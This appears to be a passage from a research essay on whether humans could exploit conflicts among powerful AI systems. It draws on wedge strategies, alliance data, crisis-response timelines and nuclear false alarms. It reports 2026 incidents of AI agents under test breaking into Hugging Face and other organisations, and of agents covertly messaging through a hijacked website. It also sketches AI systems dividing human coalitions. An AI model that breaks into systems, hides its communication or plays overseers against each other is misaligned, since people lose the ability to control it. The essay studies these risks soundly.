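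A wedge worked in Spain, which stayed out of the Second World War even though its dictator owed his victory in the civil war partly to Germany and Italy. *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* concludes that British strategy was a necessary cause of Spain's staying out. Britain controlled the sea routes that brought Spain much of its wheat and oil, and it let through enough to make neutrality worthwhile. Human control over electricity could give humans similar leverage over AI systems for a while, if the systems could not quickly find another supply.

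*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarises a study of six Chinese and Russian attempts to detach American allies between 2013 and 2021. Only one clearly succeeded, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Rewards generally worked better than pressure, which drove Australia closer to the United States. But Andrew Taffer, one of the study's analysts, said that the United States had split China from the Soviet Union by applying pressure first and offering rewards later.

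Six cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and China and Russia had more to offer than humans would have in a world run by A, B and C. Crawford's advice at the same event is more useful. He suggests that a divider ask whether it can offer the target more of what it most wants than its main opponent can, and whether it can deliver the reward alone and reasonably soon. To keep C from helping A, humans would have to make C a better offer than A's, and they could not wait a month for three parliaments to approve it. Crawford also recommends considering modest goals. Persuading C to do nothing for a week would take a smaller reward than persuading it to fight, and might be enough.

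AI systems could use wedge strategies too. Crawford warned that NATO's unanimity rule lets a competitor block the alliance by winning over one member, even a very weak one. A coalition of governments that needed unanimous consent before cutting A's power would have the same weakness, and A could make one of them a generous offer.

### How long alliances and rivalries last

Large datasets are less biased than hand-picked cases because they include alliances and rivalries that nobody exploited. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) used the ATOP treaty dataset to study 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. They report that the alliances that ended lasted 9.3 years on average, although their figures for each type of ending average about 10.5 years. About a third of all the alliances ended because a member broke the terms, after 8.8 years on average.

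These figures measure how long cooperation lasted, so they are better evidence of how often openings appear than of how long openings last. Of the 304 alliances, 105 ended in a violation. The alliances lasted roughly 3,900 years in total, so the violation rate was a little under 3% a year. A person watching a single alliance between two states would typically have waited decades for a betrayal.

AI systems would probably break alliances more often than states do. In the data, the risk that an alliance would end early, by violation or renegotiation, was 88% higher if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10% since the signing. Fast-growing AI systems' shares of power could easily change that much within months, which would put most of their alliances in the riskier group. Forming a new alliance with an outsider more than tripled the risk, though Leeds and Savun point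 out that some states look for a new partner because they already want to leave the old one.

A fall in outside threat raised the risk of an alliance ending early by 62%, though this result depends on how large a fall one counts. The Balkan League broke up this way after it beat the Ottomans. If A and B ally against humans, as some writers expect, they may be most likely to fall out once humans no longer threaten them. Humans would then be least able to exploit the split when it came, unless they had kept something in reserve, as the Ottomans had.

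Data on rivalries come closer to measuring how long a split could be exploited, but researchers disagree about what counts as a rivalry. *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (Diehl and Goertz) counts 1,166 rivalries since 1816, of which only 63 were "enduring", roughly meaning six or more military disputes over at least twenty years. *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl 2006) extended the data to 2001 and revised the criteria. It lists 290 rivalries (Cox 2010, *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End*), but only 23 of them appear in all six datasets that one comparison examined. An average length would therefore depend heavily on the definition. The broad pattern of many brief conflicts and a few very long ones depends less on it, and fits the model of usable openings, in which long-lived disputes may supply most of the chances to act.

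Klein and colleagues find that most wars within a rivalry break out at or near its start. Outsiders who want to exploit open fighting may therefore have to act before they know much about the rivals, while those who want to trade with one side can often wait.

Cox's explanation of why rivalries end gives some reason to expect shorter rivalries among AI systems. He argues that a state makes peace with an old rival only after failures at home and abroad have weakened its hardliners, usually through a dramatic change of leadership. Egypt began to change course after its defeat in 1967, Israel responded only after the 1973 war, and they signed a peace treaty in 1979. An AI system that concluded its policy had failed might be able to change it in less than twelve years and without a new leader.

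All the parties in these cases moved at human speed. If the rivals alone had moved sixty times faster, the Sino-Soviet split would have lasted six months, Yugoslavia's break with Stalin six weeks, Italy's change of sides eighteen hours, and the Soviet coup a little over an hour. None of the third parties in the table, not even the Estonians, would have been in time at their actual speed. But some of them were slow because they had time to spare. The split that Stalin exploited would still have lasted two weeks, which is long enough to close a deal that takes three days.

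## Crisis records: how fast governments and international bodies respond

The United States lost little by waiting years to exploit the split between China and the Soviet Union. Crisis records are a better guide to how fast governments can act, because officials in a crisis usually know that delay harms them. The table covers seven crises, with the response in brackets.

| Crisis | Began | Noticed | Understood | Decided | Acted |
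|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings of 11 September 2001 (order to land all aircraft) | 8:14 a.m. | 8:25 | 9:03 | Soon after 9:42 | At once |
| Run on Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 (guarantee of all deposits) | 9 March | 9 March | 9–10 March | 12 March | 13 March |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 (naval blockade) | September | 14 October | 15–16 October | 20 October | 24 October |
| COVID-19 (World Health Organization's emergency declaration) | Early December 2019 | 31 December | 20 January 2020 | 30 January | Mostly March |
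| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait (UN authorization of force) | 2 August 1990 | Same day | Same day | 29 November | 17 January 1991 |
| Ebola in West Africa (World Health Organization's emergency declaration) | December 2013 | Mid-March 2014 | 22 March | 8 August | September |
| AI agents' breach of Hugging Face, 2026 (European Commission inquiry) | July | By 16 July | 18–21 July | Undecided on 6 December | – |

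"Noticed" means that someone who could raise the alarm saw that something was wrong. "Understood" means that people knew what kind of event it was, and this measure is partly a matter of judgment. Deciding was the slowest step in four of the seven crises, and on 11 September deciding took about as long as understanding. Noticing was slowest in Cuba, and acting was slowest with COVID-19.

### Minutes to hours: 11 September 2001

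At about 8:25 a.m. on September 11, 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston heard a hijacker speaking over the radio from American Airlines Flight 11. They alerted the military at 8:38. The tapes and logs in the *Rutgers Law Review*'s *Special Section* on the attacks show that the military had nine minutes' warning before that plane crashed, and learned of the other three hijackings only after those planes had crashed.

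Even those nine minutes depended on people breaking the rules. Under the official procedure described by the 9/11 Commission, controllers were supposed to tell their supervisors, who would pass the news up to the Washington headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. A coordinator there would ask the Pentagon for help, the Pentagon would seek approval from the defence secretary's office, and the order would then go down the military chain of command. The Boston controllers instead contacted the regional air defence post directly. When its commander asked to launch two fighters, his superior told him to go ahead and said they would "get permission later", according to a Fox News summary of the hijackings.

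On September 11, 2001, fighters took off at 8:53, after the first plane had hit the World Trade Center. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* recounts that nobody knew where to send them, so they circled off Long Island. The hijackers had switched off the device that identifies a plane on radar. At 9:21, the air defence post received a false report that Flight 11, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still in the air and heading for Washington. The post launched two more fighters to meet it.

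The FAA and the military had a plan for hijackings, but it assumed that the plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time for all the approvals, and that the hijackers would not use the plane as a weapon. It called for fighters to follow five miles behind the plane. The two organisations had last dealt with a hijacking together in 1993.

Warnings to other pilots were slow too. At 9:19, United Airlines dispatcher Ed Ballinger began, on his own initiative, to warn his 16 transcontinental flights about cockpit intruders. The message reached United Flight 93 at about 9:24. The captain asked Ballinger to confirm it two minutes later, and the hijackers attacked two minutes after that.

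On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was on his first day as the FAA's national operations manager. At 9:42, his command centre learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and he soon ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. The *Special Section* puts the number at about 4,500. Nobody had given such an order before, but controllers land planes every day, and a false alarm would have cost money without killing anyone. The sky was clear of civilian traffic shortly after noon.

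The passengers on Flight 93 were even faster. The hijackers attacked at 9:28. Over the next half hour, passengers learned by phone about the attacks in New York, voted on whether to fight back, and rushed the cockpit at 9:57. The plane crashed at 10:03, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. The air defence post learned of the hijacking at 10:07 and received permission to shoot down hijacked planes at 10:31.

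The passengers had no official authority and no plan, but they were all in one place, like the Estonian parliament in 1991, and they soon had little to lose. Officials deciding whether to cut A's power would be in several countries and would have much to lose if they were wrong.

### Days: Silicon Valley Bank and Cuba

On the evening of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew about $17 billion over ten days before it collapsed in 2008. Regulators usually close a failing bank after business hours on a Friday, but they closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday morning. On Sunday evening, the US government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including those above the normal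 insurance limit of $250,000, and customers had access to their money on Monday.

The government already had experience with failing banks, because the agency that insures deposits had closed hundreds of them after the 2008 financial crisis. A 1991 law specified who had to approve an exception to the insurance limit, and officials had used it in 2008. They also had a weekend to act, when most customers could not move money, but a conflict between AI systems A and B would not pause for a weekend.

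The response came four days after the run began, but much longer after the first warning signs. Supervisors had noticed the problems but had not treated them as urgent. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, and that supervisors had not pushed hard enough for changes.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took longer to detect the Soviet missiles than to respond to them. The first medium-range missiles arrived in September 1962, but American spy planes did not fly over the western end of the island between 5 September and 14 October, first because officials feared losing a plane and then because of cloud. Analysts identified the missiles within a day of getting the photographs. President Kennedy was told on 16 October, chose a naval blockade on the 20th and put it into effect on the 24th. The Soviet Union agreed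 to withdraw the missiles on the 28th.

Those four days of deliberation probably improved Kennedy's decision. Most of his advisers initially favoured air strikes, and he later said that a decision in the first 24 hours would have been less prudent. He had time to deliberate because the Soviet leaders did not know that he had found the missiles. Humans would have similar time only if A did not know what they had seen, which would be hard to ensure if A could read their messages.

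### Weeks to months: Kuwait, Ebola and COVID-19

American intelligence saw Iraqi troops gathering near Kuwait in July 1990, but many officials and Arab leaders thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Iraq invaded on 2 August. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion within half a day and imposed sanctions four days later. It did not authorize force until 29 November, and then gave Iraq until 15 January to leave. The air campaign began on 17 January, 168 days after the invasion.

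The long wait for a vote delayed the war less than it seems to have. The United States and its allies needed months to move more than half a million troops to the region, and diplomats worked during that time. The allies could also wait because Iraqi forces stayed where they were. In 1950, the Security Council called for military help for South Korea two days after the North invaded. The Soviet Union could have vetoed that resolution, but it was boycotting the meetings.

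The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013. A laboratory identified the virus on 22 March 2014, and the World Health Organization (WHO) announced the outbreak the next day. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. On 8 August, 138 days after its announcement, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, then its highest formal alert. Almost 1,000 people had died by that day. Emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies.

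WHO decided much faster on COVID-19. It learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its advisory committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency, and WHO declared one on 30 January. Most governments then did little until March, and an independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. A month's notice of a conflict between A and B would be similarly wasted if it led only to a declaration.

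### A target for outbreaks: 7-1-7

Public health officials have a standard, called 7-1-7, for how quickly outbreaks should be detected, reported and responded to. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of outbreaks in Liberia, traces it to a proposal from July 2021. Under the standard, health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within another seven days. The early response consists of seven actions, including investigating the outbreak, obtaining laboratory confirmation, controlling infection, informing the public and setting up a body to coordinate the work.

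*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) tested the target on 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials reconstructed the dates from records and identified the causes of delays.

| Step | Target | Median | Longest | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
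| Detect | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
| Notify | 1 day | 0 days | 24 days | 71% |
| Complete the early response | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |
| All three | 15 days | – | – | 27% |

Responders missed their target slightly more often than those who had to detect the event, but detection had the longest delays. Detection was most often delayed because health workers did not know about the disease or did not suspect it, which accounted for 12 of the 41 causes of delay at that step. Notification was most often delayed because somebody failed to report. Responders most often lacked money or other resources, and next most often laboratory results and protective supplies. They had at least one action under way within a day in 80% of cases, but were delayed in finishing the other six actions.

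A government that barely met all three targets would take 15 days to respond, 50% longer than the ten-day response time in the worked example. When the rivalry runs six times faster than at first (k = 6), that delay would reduce usable openings from 4.4 a year to 2.7.

The 41 events are not a random sample, since each country chose cases that represented its main risks and had usable records. A newer study from Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, avoids much of that problem by including all 1,435 events that met national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025. The median time was zero days for detection, zero for notification and two for response. Officials met the detection target in 85% of cases, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%, but they met all three in only half. That is roughly the rate one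 would expect if failures at each step were independent.

### The official response to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until the weekend of 18 July, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Both companies made public statements the next day. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, but The National (2026) reported on 23 July that it was still unclear whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity.

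The official US response began with inquiries. By 6 August, a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter dated 9 September. The letter contained 16 questions and gave the company until 1 October to answer, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend.

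Legislation is further off. In October, two senators urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). By the time of a House hearing on 2 December, more than four months after the disclosure, members were still preparing bills. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) quotes one Republican's objection that a regulation may take two or three years to develop, and that the technology will probably look entirely different by then.

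The European Union had a head start because its AI Act was already law. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The risks covered by those rules include loss of control, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission first used its powers later that month to demand information from leading developers, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. By 9 October it had demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

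Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but officials found these insufficient. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies to its requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. By 6 December, 138 days had passed since OpenAI acknowledged its role, the same time WHO took to declare an emergency over Ebola.

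Part of the delay comes from a dispute about authority. The Act exempts research, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because it happened during testing, before the model went on the market. The Commission's AI Office is also small. According to Agence Europe, the office had 140 staff in June, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

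The reporting rules also leave a gap. OpenAI has signed a European code of practice that allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. But *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, published by The Next Web, notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without doing measurable harm. The article describes agents that took over a disused website and used it to exchange messages for two months, until outside researchers discovered them. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

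Comparing these inquiries with an emergency response is partly unfair, because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and the officials could work carefully to establish responsibility and prevent a repeat. Hugging Face, a private company, stopped the attack quickly because it owned the machines and was watching them. In a conflict between A and B, people would own far fewer of the machines.

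People who understood the cause might still be slow to act. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports two senators' warning that installing an available software fix across connected systems can take weeks or months.

### What made some responses fast

The response to Silicon Valley Bank had three advantages: officials knew who could decide, they had a procedure they had used before, and bank runs were familiar. The Security Council's condemnation of Iraq had similar advantages. The UN's founders had created the Council to deal with invasions, and its members could meet overnight. The condemnation also committed nobody to fight, which helped.

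Outbreak data suggest that knowing a disease well does not ensure a timely response. In Bochner and colleagues' sample, responders finished on time in nine of eleven outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, but in only one of ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, which health workers know well. Thailand responded on time to 99% of events involving diseases it classes as dangerous. A likely explanation is that officials had decided in advance which diseases were urgent.

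The same advantages can speed up a mistaken response. On 4 August 1964, an American destroyer off North Vietnam reported a torpedo attack. Naval attacks were familiar, the president could order retaliation, and the military already had a list of targets. American planes were bombing North Vietnam within about half a day, and Congress approved wider military action three days after the report. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that the attack had not happened. A false report of fighting between A and B could provoke a similar response, and C might have a reason to send such a report.

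Famous crises are an unrepresentative sample because historians write about the emergencies that became disasters or nearly did, and seldom about an outbreak that a district nurse stopped in two days. The Thai figures suggest that ordinary responses are much faster than the famous ones. But these records, like the diplomatic ones, omit events that nobody noticed.

A conflict between AI systems would probably resemble the famous cases more closely, because it too would be new to the people responding. Guinea had never recorded an Ebola outbreak before 2014, and the FAA had never faced several hijackings at once. The US government took about four days to respond to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, even though it was acting alone on a familiar problem and had a weekend to work in. In the invented case, three governments took about as long, which is optimistic.

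## Nuclear alarms: human judgment when a decision is due in minutes

In a missile attack, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. The United States and Russia have prepared for that decision for decades, and four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 show how people judged the warnings they received.

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive. The option matters most for missiles in underground silos, because the enemy knows where they are and nobody can move them in time. Unlike bombers, which can take off as a precaution and return, missiles can't be recalled after launch. Officials also use the term "launch under attack". According to the National Security Archive (2019), the heads of the US armed services defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, but the Strategic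 Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, used the latter for a launch that waited until officers had confirmed the attack.

### The clock of a missile attack

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites, which detect the heat of the rocket exhaust, give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, while the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15. US procedure requires two kinds of sensor to agree before officers treat an attack as real. A 1975 RAND study found that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

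| Step | Minutes after the enemy's launch |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missiles | 0–5 |
| Radars confirm them | 15 |
| Officers assess the data and brief the president, who decides | 15–23 |
| The order goes out and the missiles leave their silos | 23–30 |
| Warheads arrive | 30 |

These figures leave about eight minutes to assess the radar data, reach the president, explain the options and decide. If the first three steps take half of that, the president has four minutes to decide. A president who acted on satellite data alone would gain ten to fifteen minutes but lose an independent check. The systems of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes of warning of missiles from submarines near the coast, so the silo missiles could not have launched in time even if the president had decided at once.

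Published estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, hold an emergency conference, send the order, and launch the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Both could be right, since McNamara was counting the whole process and Brzezinski only the president's part. Estimates also depend on where the attacking missiles come from and whether the time is counted from detection by satellite or by radar.

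A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

### Four false alarms

| Alarm | Cause | Who doubted it | Grounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Test software reached live screens | Warning officers | No missiles on satellites or radars | About 8 minutes |
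| United States, 3 June 1980 | Faulty computer chip | Warning officers | No missiles on satellites or radars, inconsistent numbers | 3 minutes to the first all-clear, 32 to the end |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Stanislav Petrov | Only five missiles, a new satellite system, nothing on radar | Minutes |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | Unclear | Probably no launches on satellites | Probably under 10 minutes |

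In November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD, the US and Canadian command that runs the warning system, took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. Meanwhile, at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw data from the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so some people were sceptical from the start.

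According to the declassified record, software was simulating an attack as part of a test, and the simulation reached the live displays in a way that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce. Forden and Wright both give a simpler explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake.

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm may really be about the alarm of June 1980. In Robert Gates's memoir, an aide wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to say 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from phoning the president when a third call cancels the alarm. But Forden places the 1979 alarm shortly before nine in the morning. The June 1980 alarm came in the middle of the night, and the false numbers on its screens included 220 and 2,020.

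Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs that night from declassified papers. At 2:25 a.m., a screen at SAC showed two missiles from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC ordered its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28 because no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. But false numbers kept appearing. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a conference at 2:39 and a more senior one at 2:49, after which the airborne command post for the Pacific took off. The alarm ended at 2:57.

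NORAD correctly concluded within three minutes that there was no attack, but the conferences went on until after real Soviet missiles would have landed. According to a Senate report, the purpose of the senior conference was to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. He thinks the officers kept following their checklists because the checklists had no instructions for a screen that nobody trusted.

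The Pentagon traced the fault to a chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested the lines to the other command centres by sending a message that gave the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command centres ended their conference. Starting the engines was easy to reverse, and would have saved some of the bombers in a real attack.

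The American officers had plenty of practice. In 1979 and 1980 they held more than 3,000 routine conferences about events their sensors had detected, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be a possible threat to North America. They had never held the highest type of conference, which includes the president. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, argues that they could have ended much worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment or if the two countries had been in a serious dispute.

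### What Petrov and Yeltsin did

Relations were much worse in September 1983, with political tension over new American and Soviet missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Shortly after midnight on the 26th, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that monitored the satellites, decided that it was a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he did not trust the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

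Petrov's judgment was good, but the Soviet Union would probably not have launched missiles even if he had reported the alarm as real. NTI's popular account, *The Man Who Saved the World*, suggests that he may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. However, he could not have launched anything himself, and at least three levels of command stood between him and a decision. Officers at one of those levels would very probably have recognised the error. Even if they had not, the General Staff would probably have issued at most a preliminary order, which would have released no missiles until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

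That last point is open to dispute. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, argued that the policy became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. Few Soviet documents are available to settle the question, and much of what is known about that night comes from Petrov's own interviews. Accounts differ on whether he withheld the alert from his superiors or reported it as false. Forden points out that if the satellites had shown hundreds of missiles, the number would no longer have given Petrov a reason to doubt the alert.

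In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, the kind that might explode high in the atmosphere to blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his military advisers, for the first time.

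Forden writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full-scale attack. But he also infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no such attack from the United States, because Russian satellites were then watching the American missile fields around the clock. If so, Yeltsin had good evidence that the alarm was false. The rocket was also flying away from Russia. The opening of the briefcase shows that the warning reached Russia's leaders within minutes, but it doesn't show that any of them was close to ordering a launch.

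### Deciding faster or deciding later

In 2018, Congress asked for a study of ways to give presidents more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The study was done by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government. For the resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), Chambers, Warden and colleagues interviewed 33 experts and tested their ideas in two tabletop exercises. The report divides the decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and evaluating possible responses, and directing the forces. Officials can move back and forth between the first two phases as information arrives, and the process need not end with an order to launch.

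The study also distinguishes decisions due in minutes from those due in hours or a few days. A president would have only minutes if a massive attack were about to destroy the silos or the command system, which Chambers and colleagues consider the least likely case. It is more likely that an enemy would use nuclear weapons in a regional war, leaving the president hours or days before the military position worsened or allies lost confidence. The command system was nevertheless designed mainly for a massive attack.

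Chambers and colleagues identify four ways to relieve the pressure. A government can gain time, for example by detecting an enemy's preparations before a missile launch. It can use the available time better, mostly by rehearsing. It can reduce the need for a quick decision by having non-nuclear alternatives or forces that would survive an attack. Or it can give up the option of a quick launch.

They recommend rehearsal most strongly, because it is cheap and most of the people who would advise a president have little experience with the procedure. Perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes to the time available for a decision, because the missiles' flight time limits it.

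Chambers and colleagues reject giving up the option to launch missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. They argue that an enemy has less reason to attack if it cannot be sure of destroying the missiles on the ground. If both sides took their missiles off alert, a crisis might start a race to put them back on, and the side that was ahead might strike before the other had finished. They also note that officers identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision, and that a president who fails to respond in time to a real threat has made a mistake too.

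Critics reply that the option to launch quickly adds danger without much deterrence. Wright calculates that if Russia destroyed all 450 American silo missiles, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. He finds it absurd that 1,500 warheads would deter Russia but 1,050 would not. He also responds to the worry about a race to put the missiles back on alert, arguing that nobody would need to do so if the war plans did not include a quick launch.

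In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes keeping the quick option but adding a slower one. A president who is unsure about a warning could order a response that begins a few hours later, then cancel it if the alarm proves false. If the attack is real and kills the president, the response would go ahead under limited authority granted in advance.

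The proposal eases a trade-off that *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) takes from statistics. When the evidence is fixed, a rule that makes people less likely to launch by mistake also makes them more likely to ignore a real attack. A few hours' delay brings new evidence, including whether any warheads have landed, so it can reduce both risks.

The critics' argument about the silos is stronger, partly because Chambers and colleagues accept that the submarines would survive and that an attempt to disarm the United States is extremely unlikely. Both sides also want forces and communications that can survive an attack, so they agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

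The same principle would apply to officials who still controlled some power stations in a world run by A and B. If A could seize the stations within minutes, the officials would have to act on the first report of a conflict or lose their leverage. Manual switches that A could not reach would let them wait for a better report.

### AI in early warning and nuclear command

AI could make warnings more accurate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the argument that better systems would detect attacks sooner and more reliably, giving leaders longer to think. In June 1980, an AI program that compared the warning screens with the raw sensor data could have rejected the false numbers within seconds, though much simpler software could have done that too.

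One argument against using AI to assess nuclear alarms is that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. Podvig adds that in 1980 a phone call to NORAD could settle whether an alarm was real because NORAD had the sensor data, but a call will not help if the people who answer do not know how an AI system reached its assessment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that adversaries could manipulate the systems and that leaders in a crisis might rely on them too much. A system might also miss something obvious to a person, as it was obvious to Petrov that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

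Automating the launch itself is a more extreme step, but the Soviet Union went part of the way. Its Perimeter system could check for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for contact with the leadership. If it found explosions and no contact, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker.

Other states might have a reason to go further. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British MPs and members of the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. Their results were not entirely consistent, but they suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable if a machine would carry it out. A government that wanted to frighten its opponents might therefore accept a greater risk of accidents.

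Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. The wording varies. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. India's promise, from February, covers only decisions.

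In July the Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. The Association calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promise, especially a weaker state that was losing ground. Even if they all did, it might achieve little, since people were in the loop throughout the night of 3 June 1980 and the alarm still lasted half an hour.

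### What carries over to conflicts among AI systems

Officers judged these warnings well in minutes because their governments had foreseen the event, given them sensors and procedures, and left them free to do nothing. With similar preparation, people might respond to some conflicts among AI systems much faster than ministers or the Security Council usually do. A nuclear launch on warning would take less than half an hour from first detection to missile departure. In the worked example, the average window starts at 60 days. If people could respond in half an hour, the number of usable openings would keep rising until the rivalry ran almost 2,900 times faster. But responding that fast depends on permanent staff, dedicated communications and a list of prepared options. Officials deciding whether to cut A's power or sell it more would have none of these unless they had settled the choice beforehand.

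The alarms also tested only whether people could hold back on a false warning, whereas humans would have to act to take advantage of a conflict among rival AI systems. Doing nothing was the right response in all four cases, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right each time. Since the record contains no real attack, it cannot show how often people would dismiss a true warning, as a suspicious Stalin did in 1941.

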